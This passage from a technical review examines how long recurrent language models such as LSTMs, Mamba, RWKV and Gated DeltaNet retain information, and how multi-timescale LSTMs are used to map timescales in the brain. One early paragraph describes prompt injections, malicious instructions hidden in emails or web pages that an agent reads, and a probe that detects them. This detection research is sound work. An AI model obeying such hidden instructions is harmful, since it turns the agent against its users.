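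As with BERT's slow waves, a slow feature in these transformers isn't evidence that the model forgets slowly, because the stored value is in the autoencoder. Luo and colleagues also found that, in ordinary sparse autoencoders, a feature's signal lasted longer in natural documents than in sentences joined from different documents. Much of the persistence therefore comes from text that stays on one topic.

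The same caution applies to their test on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They trained a simple classifier at the end of the suspicious passage to recognise an injection, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features worked best at first but fell towards chance, while slow features kept more of the signal. The autoencoder's own stored values would produce some of this advantage even if the model had retained nothing. However, the model does use the slow directions, because pushing its state along them changed its judgement about whether an injection had occurred more than pushing it along the other directions did.

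*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that splits each state of a model into a part that earlier states predict and a part that is new. In Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow half of the model's activity and 0.18 to the fast half, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new part scored 0.19 with the slow half and 0.75 with the fast half. Standard sparse autoencoders scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they capture fast changes better than slow ones. A standard autoencoder may therefore find few slow features even when the model has many slow directions.

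For models with a true recurrent state, *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) learns directions from the state itself. The main experiments used Qwen3.5-0.8B. In its Gated DeltaNet layers, the state is a matrix, and each token adds a simple matrix to it. Young tested the effect of replacing single additions with learned ones and of removing them. Replacement kept the model's predictions closer to the original ones than removal did at 92.4% of positions, and at 88.1% in a Mamba-2 model. A similar test in an RWKV-7 model gave 45.3%, about chance.

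Young sorts these directions by how closely they match the model's own additions and doesn't measure how long they last. But the update rule shows how their speeds could differ:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t\,k_t k_t^{\top})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,k_t v_t^{\top}$$

The forget gate $\alpha_t$ is one number for the whole matrix $S$, so it shrinks every direction equally. The term $k_t k_t^{\top}$ removes only what lies along the current token's key, $k_t$. A direction that later keys rarely overlap will therefore last longer than one they often overlap. Fewer than 1% of Young's individual directions reappeared when the autoencoder was trained again, so researchers would have to compare groups of directions across training runs.

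## Networks built with slow and fast units

In an ordinary trained network, slow units can differ from fast ones in more than speed, so the effect of speed alone is hard to measure. Chien and colleagues' slow controllers, for example, were also strongly connected. Researchers can avoid this problem by setting the speeds before training. If the units start out alike in every other way, any later difference between slow and fast ones must result from those settings. Researchers can also use such networks to test whether extra slow units improve prediction.

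### Earlier designs and their update rules

Researchers first built such networks to make long-range patterns easier to learn. During training, the error signal from a late output must pass back through every update to reach an early input, and it usually shrinks at each one. El Hihi and Bengio (1996), in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, shortened this path by adding layers that update only every few steps. Suppose each update preserves 90% of the signal. Over 100 steps, a unit that updates every step preserves about 0.003% of the signal, while one that updates every tenth step preserves about 35%.

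Networks with more timescales did better on two artificial tasks. In the first, the network was given one of two three-number patterns, followed by up to 97 steps of noise, and then had to report which pattern it was. Errors fell as the number of timescales increased, up to six. The data for the second task, however, came from a network that itself had four timescales.

Koutník, Greff and colleagues (2014), in *A Clockwork RNN*, divided the hidden units into modules and gave each module $i$ a fixed period $T_i$ of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on:

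$$h^{(i)}_t=\begin{cases}\text{a new value} & \text{if } t \text{ is a multiple of } T_i\\ h^{(i)}_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At step 6, the modules with periods 1 and 2 compute new values and the slower ones keep their old values. The largest of these networks misclassified 16.8% of recordings of 25 spoken words, compared with 34.2% for an LSTM with about as many weights.

"A Clockwork RNN" reports no tests on text, where a fixed clock has a serious drawback. A module with period 8 updates only at every eighth token and receives no signals from faster modules, so it gets no information about the seven tokens in between. Skipping is less of a problem with sound, because neighbouring slices are often similar, but a skipped word could be "not" or the subject of the sentence.

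Mikolov, Joulin and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, let their slow units read every word. They added these units, which they call context units, to a simple recurrent network:

$$s_t = 0.95\,s_{t-1} + 0.05\,B x_t$$

$B$ is a matrix of learned weights. Each word's contribution to the slow units fades with a timescale of 19.5 words, so these units record which words occurred recently. The fast units receive this record, the current word, and their own previous values.

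Mikolov and colleagues scored their models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the next word. On the Penn Treebank, adding 40 slow units to 100 fast ones lowered perplexity from 129 to 115, the same as a 100-unit LSTM. A network with 300 fast units and no slow ones still had a perplexity of 129. On Wikipedia text, where the topic matters more, adding 40 slow units lowered perplexity from 245 to 189.

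They also trained a separate rate for each context unit. These runs used a faster but less accurate output layer, so the scores are a little worse.

| Fast units | Context units | Perplexity with all rates fixed at 0.95 | Perplexity with learned rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 156 | 156 |
| 25 | 25 | 150 | 145 |
| 0 | 50 | 344 | 157 |
| 100 | 40 | 127 | 127 |

A network with only slow units predicts very badly, because the latest word makes up just 5% of each update and the units barely register word order. When training could change the rates, some context units could become fast enough to respond to the latest word and track word order. With 100 ordinary fast units in the network, learned rates brought no benefit, so a single slow speed was enough.

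In *Fast-Slow Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mujika, Meier and Steger, 2017), the difference in speed comes from how the cells are connected. The network passes each character through a chain of two or four fast LSTM cells, and a slow cell updates once, between the first and second of them:

$$h^{F_1}_t = f(h^{F_k}_{t-1}, x_t),\qquad h^{S}_t = f(h^{S}_{t-1}, h^{F_1}_t),\qquad h^{F_2}_t = f(h^{F_1}_t, h^{S}_t)$$

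Here a "cell" is a whole group of units, $F_k$ is the last fast cell in the chain, and each $f$ has its own weights. The fast state updates several times per character, and the slow state updates only once. The architecture doesn't force the slow cell to keep its contents, so Mujika and colleagues checked whether it did. The slow cell's state changed less from one character to the next than the state of any other layer they measured, and it affected predictions further ahead than the fast state did.

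On Wikipedia text, this network scored 1.49 bits per character, compared with 1.61 for five stacked LSTM layers with about as many weights. Bits per character is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct next character, so lower is better. Adding even slower layers made the test results worse, because the network overfitted its training text.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Ordered Neurons*, fixed only the order of the units' speeds. Their LSTM has an additional "master" forget gate. To compute it, the network divides a total of 1 among the units and takes running sums. With four units, shares of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 give gate values of 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The values can never fall along the order, so clearing a later unit means clearing all the earlier ones too. A master input gate works in the opposite direction, and the two combine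 with the ordinary forget gate $f_t$:

$$\hat f_t = \tilde f_t\,(f_t\,\tilde i_t + 1 - \tilde i_t)$$

If the master forget gate $\tilde f_t$ is 0, the unit loses its old value. If it is 1 and the master input gate $\tilde i_t$ is 0, the unit keeps its value. If both are 1, the ordinary forget gate controls how much of the old value remains. The network can clear a few units at the start of the order when a short phrase ends, and many more when a clause ends. This suits language better than updating units on a fixed clock, because phrases and clauses vary in length. On the Penn Treebank, the model reached a perplexity of 56.17, compared with 57.3 for the best published result from an ordinary LSTM with the same number of layers and units.

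### Setting the speeds of an LSTM

Mahto and colleagues gave each unit its own timescale by fixing the constant in its forget gate. Solving their formula for the representational timescale $T$ gives

$$b_f = -\log\!\big(e^{1/T} - 1\big)$$

The input gate's constant bias is the negative of the forget gate's, $b_i = -b_f$. If nothing else affects the gates, the two gate values add up to 1, so a unit that keeps more of its old value writes less of the new one.

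| Assigned timescale | Forget-gate constant | Forget gate | Input gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 words | −3.30 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 3 words | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 20 words | 2.97 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 300 words | 5.70 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

Training could not change these constants, but it set all the other gate weights, so a slow unit could still learn to clear itself at a particular word. In principle, training could also have cancelled the assigned speeds, so Mahto and colleagues computed each unit's timescale from its average forget gate after training. The computed timescales correlated strongly with the assigned ones.

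The word-level model by Mahto and colleagues has three layers. Half of the 1,150 units in the first layer have a timescale of 3 words, and the other half have a timescale of 4 words. The second layer also has 1,150 units, and their timescales follow the inverse gamma distribution that the researchers' theory predicts for language. About 80% of these timescales are below 20 words, and the rest extend into the thousands. The third layer has 400 units, whose timescales are learned in training as usual. Mahto and colleagues chose this arrangement by experiment. The first layer always worked best with timescales of 1 to 5 words, and the choice of timescales made no difference in the third.

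### How much prediction improves

The multi-timescale model predicted text better than an ordinary LSTM of the same size, mainly because it predicted rare words better. The table gives perplexities, with words grouped by how often they occur in the training text.

| Occurrences in training | Penn Treebank, ordinary | Penn Treebank, multi-timescale | WikiText-2, ordinary | WikiText-2, multi-timescale |
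|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 | 7.49 | 7.46 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 | 49.70 | 48.52 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 | 320.59 | 308.43 |
| fewer than 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 | 4,631.08 | 4,318.72 |
| all words | 61.40 | 59.69 | 69.88 | 68.08 |

On the Penn Treebank, the multi-timescale model gave the right word about 3% more probability on average than the ordinary model did. For the rarest words the gain was about 7%, though the model still typically gave them a probability of only about 1 in 2,100. The improvement is small but consistent. Over five training runs, the ordinary model had an average perplexity of 61.64 and the multi-timescale model 59.63, with standard errors below 0.3.

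Mahto and colleagues also repeated the comparison with an older version of their software, which brought the ordinary LSTM closer to its published score. The multi-timescale model again had a lower perplexity overall (57.58 versus 58.98), but its perplexity on the most common words was slightly higher (6.79 versus 6.59). The gain on rare words may therefore come with slightly worse predictions of common words, perhaps because predicting common words depends mostly on the last few words, and the model has fewer fast units to track those.

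They also tested the idea on an artificial language with two kinds of brackets, nested as in "( [ ] )". The distance between an opening bracket and its partner is exactly how long the network must remember it. The networks had one layer of 256 units and had to predict which closing brackets could come next. A sequence counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right. The multi-timescale network got 93.82% of sequences right, compared with 91.66% for the ordinary one. Both networks got most sequences right when no pair was more than 75 steps apart. At longer distances, where we would expect slow units to help, the multi-timescale network got 5 to 10% more sequences right.

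The multi-timescale model's advantage could come from having slow units at the start of training, so these results don't show that the speeds have to stay fixed. The ordinary LSTM's gate constants start near zero, which puts its forget gates near 0.5 and gives a timescale of about 1.4 words. At that setting, only about a millionth of a value is left after 20 words, so at first the network gets almost no signal that a distant word matters. Training an LSTM that starts with the multi-timescale model's constants but can change them would test whether the starting point explains the advantage.

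### Removing units by assigned speed

Mahto and colleagues next sorted the second layer's units by assigned timescale, divided them into 23 groups of 50, and set the output of one group at a time to zero. They compared the model's perplexity with and without each group.

| Assigned timescale of the removed units | Words whose prediction suffered most |
|---|---|
| 20 to 300 words | rare words |
| 5 to 10 words | words with 1,000 to 10,000 occurrences |
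| less than 1 word | the most common words |

The pattern was similar on WikiText-2 and with the older software. These results are better evidence about speed than the earlier ablations of slow units, because the groups differed only in their gate constants before training, so those settings must have led to the different roles. However, each setting determines how much a unit writes as well as how much it keeps. A unit with a timescale of 300 words starts with its input gate almost shut, so its role could come partly from averaging over many words instead of responding strongly to one.

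The ablation shows that slow units help predict rare words. Mahto and colleagues describe this as the model routing information about rare words through slow units, but the ablation does not show that the units store the words themselves. A slow unit might instead track the topic, which in an article about sailing, for example, would make "rudder" more likely even if the word had not yet appeared. This fits Khandelwal and colleagues' findings that distant context helps most with rare words and that the model retains little of that context's exact wording.

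*A unifying computational account of temporal context effects in language* (Vo, Jain and colleagues, 2023) looked more directly at what the units in such a model represent. According to *Exploring Temporal Sensitivity in the Brain Using Multi-timescale Language Models* (Ling, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024), units with timescales of a word to a sentence best represented parts of speech, while units with timescales of a paragraph or more best represented topics.

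### Whether ordinary networks work the same way

Imposing speeds on units shows what a network can do with slow units, but slow units may have a different role in an ordinary network. The ordinary LSTM in the same study had fewer slow units, and they were spread more evenly over its layers. On the Penn Treebank, the effect of changing a word lasted longer in its first layer than in its second, the reverse of the imposed arrangement. We therefore can't assume that its slow units also specialise in rare words. Researchers could test this by sorting the ordinary model's units by measured timescale and repeating the ablations.

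Updating layers at different speeds can also contribute less to a model's score than it seems to. *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) introduced a character model that learns when each layer should update. When a layer detects the end of a segment, such as a word, it passes a summary to the layer above and clears its own cell state. Until then, the layer above normally keeps its state unchanged. In *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* (2018), Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues retrained this model on the Penn Treebank and varied its parts. One change simplified the output layer, which combines the three layers' states to predict the next character.

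| Output layer | Ordinary three-layer LSTM | Multiscale LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for each model | 1.32 bits per character | 1.27 |
| Same simpler version for both | 1.26 | 1.25 |

The multiscale model's advantage almost disappeared when the model it was compared with had the same output layer. The difference in speed between its layers also had little effect. In one version, the first layer detected boundaries 4.67 times as often as the second, and in another 1.48 times as often, yet both versions scored 1.27. Kádár and colleagues could not reproduce the original model's neat division of text into words, and found no relationship between how a model divided the text and how well it predicted it.

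These results do not show that fixed speeds are harmful, because this model learns its boundaries. Mikolov and colleagues' network of slow units provides better evidence, since its perplexity rose from 157 to 344 when its rates were fixed. Outside language, *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) tested clockwork networks with periods of 1, 4 and 8 on a robot control task in which the relevant state changes at irregular times. The clockwork networks needed twice as much training as the other networks and made large errors when the pattern of actions differed from training. Mahto and colleagues' design is less rigid, because the gates still respond to each word.

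### Using the units to estimate timescales in the brain

Neuroscientists have used multi-timescale LSTMs to estimate how much of the preceding language affects each brain region's response. In earlier studies, researchers played scrambled stories to listeners and looked for regions that responded weakly when the words or sentences were out of order. This method can distinguish only a few levels, such as words, sentences and paragraphs, whereas the LSTM has units with hundreds of different timescales.

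Jain, Vo and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable multi-timescale models for predicting fMRI responses to continuous natural speech*, used recordings of six people listening to 27 spoken stories of 10 to 15 minutes each. A scanner measured blood oxygen throughout the brain every two seconds. They ran the transcripts through a multi-timescale LSTM, recorded the second layer's units, and fitted a linear model that predicts the response of each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue. They used 26 stories for fitting and one for testing. A voxel's timescale is then an average of the units' assigned timescales $T_p$, weighted by the squares of their weights $\beta_p$ in the linear model:

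$$T_v = \exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_p \beta_p^2 \log T_p}{\sum_p \beta_p^2}\right)$$

For example, suppose a voxel's response depends on two units, one with a timescale of 2 words and a weight of 3, and one with a timescale of 200 words and a weight of 1. The voxel's timescale is then about 3 words. If the weights are swapped, it is about 126 words.

The estimated timescales were short in the auditory cortex and lengthened gradually towards the parietal region behind and above it. They also lengthened towards the front of the prefrontal cortex. The resulting map broadly matches those from scrambled stories but is more detailed. However, the multi-timescale model explained about as much of the brain response as the alternatives did, so its accuracy alone doesn't justify preferring its map.

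The map also depends on how researchers match words to scans. The usual method adds up a unit's values over the words spoken around each scan. If a slow unit stays at 0.8, four words give 3.2 and eight words give 6.4, so the result mostly reflects how fast the speaker talks. With this method, the auditory cortex seemed to have medium and long timescales. Jain and colleagues instead drew a smooth curve through each unit's values, with wider smoothing for slower units, and the estimated auditory timescales became short. The correction makes sense, but they also cited the more plausible auditory result as evidence for it, so the agreement with earlier maps in that region is weaker confirmation than it would otherwise be.

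Jain and colleagues interpret a voxel's timescale as the average number of words over which it integrates. But the linear model shows only that the voxel's activity resembles that of slow units. A region that responded to each word about food would also resemble a slow unit throughout a long passage about a meal, even if it retained nothing from earlier words. A context-swap test, like the one that Chien and Honey ran on listeners, could distinguish such a region from one that integrates over many words.

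Scans two seconds apart also blur several words together. Ling and colleagues therefore used EEG, which records voltages on the scalp and can follow changes within a single word. They analysed recordings of 19 people listening to the first chapter of *Alice in Wonderland*, and tried to predict each unit's value from a tenth-of-a-second window of EEG. They repeated this for windows from 2 seconds before to 4 seconds after the start of each of 800 words, then averaged the results over groups of units.

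| Assigned timescale of the units | When EEG predicted them better than chance |
|---|---|
| less than 1.2 words | mainly from 0.18 seconds before the word to 0.79 seconds after |
| 2.7 to 7.4 words | most of the time from 2 seconds before to 2 seconds after |
| 7.4 to 7,000 words | for 0.36 seconds after the word began |
| more than 7,000 words | never |

The first two rows fit the idea that the brain keeps some information longer than other information. At about three words per second, a timescale of 2.7 to 7.4 words corresponds to 0.9 to 2.5 seconds. The EEG patterns for these units also stayed similar for longer than those for the fastest units. At most points in the four-second range, a predictor fitted to one moment usually worked for about a second around it. For the fastest units, predictors worked this way only around the word itself.

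But a slow unit could produce a wide window even if the brain kept no information about the original word. The unit's value hardly changes over the next few words, so EEG that reflects only a later word can still predict the unit's value at the original word. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that neighbouring words share information. As a check, they used EEG to predict word vectors that don't depend on context, and could do so only until about 0.7 seconds after the word began. This doesn't rule out the problem, because these vectors, unlike the values of slow units, can change completely from one word to the next.

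The results for the slower units contradicted the researchers' prediction that longer timescales would give longer windows. The test could not work for the slowest group, because the chapter has only about 2,100 words. For units with timescales between 7.4 and 7,000 words, the researchers suggest that the units may become active too rarely to detect. Their cleaning of the EEG may also explain the result. They filtered out fluctuations slower than 0.1 cycles per second, which removes any pattern that takes much more than 10 seconds, or about 30 words, to repeat. They also removed steady drifts from each six-second stretch. If a brain region's voltage stayed raised throughout a long passage, this cleaning would have removed most of the signal they were looking for.

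## Memory decay in current recurrent language models

Recurrent layers have returned to large language models, usually mixed with attention. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning combines Mamba-2 layers with attention, as Wang and Reid note in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026). *cuDNN Linear Attention* (November 2026) presented faster code for running five recurrent designs on NVIDIA's chips, including Mamba-2 and the recurrent layer of the Kimi Linear model. Falcon Mamba 7B (2024) has no attention, so it can retain information about a text only in its recurrent state.

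### The Mamba update

A Mamba layer treats each coordinate of its input as a separate channel. As Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, set out, each channel has its own list of stored numbers, typically 16 in the original Mamba. At every token, the layer updates each of them by the same rule:

$$h_t = e^{\Delta_t A}\,h_{t-1} + \Delta_t B_t x_t$$

Here the hidden unit is a single stored number $h$, $x_t$ is the channel's input, and $A$ is a negative number learned separately for each hidden unit. The layer computes $B_t$ and a positive number $\Delta_t$ from its input at the current token. The factor $e^{\Delta_t A}$ corresponds to an LSTM's forget gate, and $\Delta_t B_t$ corresponds to its input gate.

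| $\Delta$ | $A$ | Share kept per token | Timescale if $\Delta$ stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1 | 99% | 100 tokens |
| 0.01 | −16 | 85% | 6.25 tokens |
| 1 | −1 | 37% | 1 token |
| 1 | −16 | almost none | 0.06 tokens |

The resemblance to a forget gate is exact when $A$ is −1. Mamba computes $\Delta_t$ as $\log(1+e^{z_t})$, where $z_t$ is a learned constant plus a term that depends on the input. It follows that

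$$e^{-\Delta_t} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z_t}} = \sigma(-z_t)$$

which is an ordinary LSTM gate with the sign of its argument reversed. When $A$ is −16, the share kept is the same gate raised to the 16th power.

Decay is easier to read here than in an LSTM because the layer's previous state does not affect its gates, and no stored number feeds into another. Old information therefore can't leave a unit and return to it through other units. Over several tokens, a unit keeps exactly $e^{A(\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots)}$ of its earlier value. The LSTMs in which Levy and colleagues computed all gates from the current word alone had the same property.

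The values of $\Delta$ add up over a stretch of text, so their average, unlike an LSTM's average forget gate, gives the correct share of a value that remains at the end. Neither average shows whether the value faded gradually or disappeared at a single token.

The calculation covers only storage within one layer. That layer's input already contains information about earlier tokens, from lower layers and from a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. Measuring how long a token affects the whole model still requires a test such as swapping the earlier text.

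Mamba's gating is also less flexible than an LSTM's. An LSTM cell can count by opening its forget and input gates together, but in Mamba a high $\Delta$ erases the old value as it writes the new one. A large $B_t$ can partly compensate for this.

### The claim that Mamba has a single timescale

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) list "single-timescale temporal processing" among Mamba's structural limits. They argue that $\Delta$ is fixed after training and that the model therefore can't adapt its speed to the input.

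Both claims are wrong. Even if $\Delta$ were constant, units with $A$ at −1 and −16 would have timescales that differ by a factor of 16. Only the constant part of $z_t$ is fixed after training. Elsewhere in the paper, Mohan and colleagues give a formula for $\Delta$ that adds a term for the input.

Suppose the constant is −4.6 and $A$ is −1. When the input adds nothing, $\Delta$ is 0.01 and the unit keeps 99% of its value. It keeps 93% when the input adds 2 and only 40% when the input adds 5. The same unit can therefore hold a value for a hundred tokens or lose most of it in one, depending on the input.

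Trained models do vary $\Delta$ from word to word. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) found that $\Delta$ helps to predict how long people take to read each word, which a constant could not do. In the best layer, it did so about as well as surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word is according to the transformer GPT-2.

Mohan and colleagues base their claim on layer 20 of Mamba-130M, where the constant hardly changed late in training and removing it drastically changed the model's predictions. But removing a constant of −4.6 would raise $\Delta$ from 0.01 to 0.69, so a unit that kept 99% of its value per token would keep 50%. We would expect that to damage the model no matter how strongly $\Delta$ also responds to the input.

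One modified version of Mamba has three parallel branches that start at different decay rates. For the smallest model, the average score on RULER, a long-context benchmark, rose from 72.57% to 81.67%. The modified version also included six other changes that were not tested separately, so the gain can't be credited to the extra timescales.

All the units in a channel share one $\Delta$, so they speed up and slow down together. The channel therefore can't hold one unit's value while clearing another's if the two units have a similar $A$.

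### Fixed, shared and separate forget rates

Other recurrent designs divide up their forget rates differently. In the table, a head is a group of channels that work together and share a gate.

| Design | Forget rates | Change with the input |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV (2023 version) | one per channel | no |
| Mamba | one per stored number, with one Δ per channel | yes |
| Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet | one per head | yes |
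| Kimi Delta Attention | one per key channel | yes |

In early RWKV, the decay is "a single static parameter per channel" (*All Routes Lead to Collapse*, 2026), so researchers can read the forget rates directly from the weights. *RWKV* (2023) plots them for a model with 169 million parameters. Many channels in the first layer keep almost nothing from one token to the next, while several in the last layers keep all or nearly all of it. This agrees with the LSTM studies in which higher layers usually retained information for longer.

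The researchers also traced a fact through a larger RWKV model. Layer 4 retrieved the Eiffel Tower's location just after the model read "The Eiffel". The model then carried this information forward, mostly in layer 20, to the token "of", where it had to predict "Paris".

Kimi Linear's recurrent layer, Kimi Delta Attention, builds on Gated DeltaNet, as *SWGDN* (2026) explains. It replaces Gated DeltaNet's single forget gate with a list $\alpha_t$, which has one entry for each row of the state matrix $S$:

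$$S_t = (I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top})\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

Suppose the gate stays at 0.99 for one row and at 0.5 for another. If nothing new is written, the first row keeps 90% of its contents after ten tokens and the second keeps 0.1%. In Gated DeltaNet, all rows within a head decay at the same rate, though different heads can have different rates.

The forget gate accounts for only part of the memory loss in these designs, because later keys also erase stored content they overlap with. *DAMI* (2026) gives a retention formula for Gated DeltaNet that explicitly leaves out this interference from later tokens, so a timescale computed from it may be too long. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out that Kimi Delta Attention uses the same number $\beta_t$ for erasing along the key and for writing. A newer variant, Gated DeltaNet-2, uses a separate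 gate for each operation.

### How many channels are slow

The LSTMs had a small, distinct group of slow units among many fast ones. Evidence on whether the newer designs have a similar split is mixed, partly because researchers define slowness differently.

*LongMamba* (Ye, Xia and colleagues, 2025) expanded the Mamba update to calculate how much each token contributes to each later output. In Mamba-130M, most channels responded only to nearby tokens, while others responded to tokens across the whole 2,000-token training length. The paper calls the first group local channels and the second global channels.

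Ye and colleagues calculated how much of an old value each channel keeps over the training length, and classed a channel as global if that share exceeded a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the best benchmark scores. It was 0.05 for Mamba-2 with 1.3 billion parameters, which corresponds to a timescale of about 670 tokens, and 10⁻³⁰ for Mamba with 1.4 billion, which corresponds to about 30 tokens. A "global" channel in the Mamba model may therefore retain almost nothing from the start of a 2,000-token text, and the two models' counts of global channels are not comparable.

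Cao (2026), in *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences*, found that most heads in trained Mamba-2 models have similar, fast timescales. But Cao computed these timescales from $A$ alone. Two heads with $A = -1$ would be assigned the same timescale, even if average $\Delta$ values of 0.001 and 0.1 gave them actual timescales of 1,000 and 10 tokens.

*A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) measured memory decay more directly, by multiplying the actual forget gates of a one-layer model over held-out text and recording how long each product took to fall to 1/e. Six of the 15 heads had timescales of 1 to 3 tokens, and the other nine ranged from 5 to 322. Nothing in the design made the heads different, so the differences came from training, as in an ordinary LSTM.

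Most heads here are slow, whereas more than 90% of the units in Mahto and colleagues' LSTM had timescales below 10 words. The difference might shrink if only heads above 10 tokens were counted as slow. The researchers describe two separate pools of heads, but with only 15 heads, the gap between the pools, from 3 to 5 tokens, could easily be chance. Training produces a wide range of speeds in this model, but the pattern of a few slow units among many fast ones may not hold for every recurrent design.

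Cao also changed the timescales and measured the effect, much as Mahto and colleagues did with an LSTM. In the modified models, the timescales are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and lengthen as the text goes on. Cao then tested whether each model could retrieve a sentence from a long, irrelevant text.

| Model | Average retrieval, standard | Average retrieval, modified |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 180 million parameters | 6.3% | 18.8% |
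| Mamba-2, 440 million | 24.4% | 28.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 180 million | 28.9% | 29.8% |
| RWKV-7, 180 million | 25.5% | 25.1% |

Only Mamba-2 improved much, but the smaller Mamba-2 model's average on general language benchmarks barely changed, from 38.7 to 38.8. The models use both the new spacing and the lengthening, so the table doesn't show which one helped.

### Texts longer than the training passages

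Slow channels retain too little information when a text is much longer than those in training. A channel that keeps 5% of a value over 2,000 tokens keeps about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of it over 16,000. Ye and colleagues found that even the global channels could no longer retain information over long distances at that length.

Ye and colleagues' remedy needs no retraining. They skip every token whose $\Delta$ is below a threshold, but only in global channels, so that these tokens neither decay nor update the state. They set the threshold so that the total decay over the long text matches that over a text of the training length. This roughly doubled Mamba-1.4B's average score on LongBench-E, a collection of long-text tasks, from 8.37% to 17.33%. An earlier method that dropped tokens from all channels reached 13.38%. Zamba2, which mixes Mamba-2 with attention, improved from 11.43% to 17.82%, so decay in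 the recurrent layers can limit a hybrid too. They tuned their settings on the same benchmark, which probably inflates these gains somewhat.

Reducing decay is not enough by itself. In *Mamba with Hierarchical Memory*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a version of Mamba-2 that adjusts $\Delta$ to suppress the cumulative decay. It had lower perplexity than Ye and colleagues' method at every tested length, but scored only 9.57 on LongBench, against 13.73 for that method and 7.1 for the unmodified model. A model can evidently predict the next token well in a long text without retaining the details needed to answer questions about it.

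Wang and colleagues blame the fixed size of the state, a limit similar to one Jelassi and colleagues derived by counting. The benchmark scores don't establish that these texts had reached the limit. With its decay suppressed, the model may instead have kept the wrong information.

### Why Mamba remembers the start of a list

People tend to recall the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, found the same pattern in Falcon Mamba 7B. They gave it lists of 8 to 128 short facts such as "Mike likes Sara", then repeated the start of one fact and checked whether the model supplied the right name. They used 50 lists for each position.

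Recent items have an advantage, as we would expect from decay, since forget gates have acted on them fewer times. When Airlangga and colleagues put random tokens between the list and the question, accuracy fell at all positions, especially for recent items.

Decay should make the first item in a list the hardest to recall, so its advantage needs another explanation. Airlangga and colleagues looked for channels in which more than 70% of the stored numbers keep at least 70% of their value over the whole list. Such channels were rare and concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

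This test is demanding because, in a channel with 16 stored numbers and $A$ from −1 to −16, at least 12 of the numbers have to pass, so $\Delta$ can total at most about 0.03 over the entire list. A channel with such a low $\Delta$ also writes very little, which protects old contents from new ones.

Airlangga and colleagues then set the forget gates of these channels to zero at the first fact, in the three layers that had the most of them. Recall of the first item dropped sharply, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. Some slow channels had to be carrying the first item, because fast ones would have lost it by the end of the list, but the experiment also shows that three layers carry much of it. However, setting a forget gate to zero erases only what the channel held before that token. The channel can still store the token itself, so the experiment does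 not fully block the first fact, as Airlangga and colleagues suggest.

Starting from an empty state may also favour early items. When the researchers started layer 31 with random values instead of zeros, recall improved mainly for items in the middle of the list.

Lists that repeated the same verb produced a deeper dip in the middle than lists with varied verbs. Airlangga and colleagues attribute this to $\Delta$, but their evidence conflicts. On average, frequent repetition lowered $\Delta$, which should slow forgetting, yet early tokens contributed less to the final state in repetitive sequences. The paper also gives contradictory descriptions of how $\Delta$ changes in the early layers. Repetition clearly affects the gates, but it may not make the model forget faster.

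### What the state loses

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, tried to recover the entire text, whereas a test using a list of names covers only what the question asks for. They ran a frozen Mamba model over a passage, copied its final state into a second Mamba model, and trained the second model to reproduce the passage. They trained a separate second model for each passage length.

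For Mamba-130M, the overlap between the original passage and its reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 tokens and 66.6 at 256. Larger models generally reconstructed long passages better.

Limited state size can't explain this loss. Mamba-130M has 24 layers, each with 1,536 channels of 16 numbers, so its state contains about 590,000 numbers for 256 tokens. Koren and colleagues show that the state size needed to recall pairs of items grows linearly with the number of pairs, but only logarithmically with vocabulary size. The model was trained to predict the next token, and it probably never learned to store every word in a recoverable form.

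The models omitted numbers most often. When reconstructing 256-token passages of news text, the 130M model omitted 50.8% of the numbers and the 1.4B model omitted 22.7%. The models also often omitted names of organisations, and they reconstructed tweets in African American Vernacular English less accurately than their equivalents in standard American English. Hossain and colleagues found that the kinds of token the model lost most often tended to be rarer in its training text.

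Numbers may also be harder to reconstruct because the second model is itself a language model. It can predict a missing "of" from the surrounding words, but not whether a missing number was 42 or 57. Correctly reconstructing a word is therefore weaker evidence that the state stored it than correctly reconstructing a number. A failed reconstruction doesn't prove that the information was lost either, since the second model may be unable to decode something the state contains.

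The evidence about position is also unclear. Hossain and colleagues write that the model omits early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, which is what we would expect if memory decays. But the caption of the plot they cite describes more errors at later positions. Errors could build up there because the second model generates the passage from left to right, and each mistake can lead to an error in the next token.

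### When the gate responds too late

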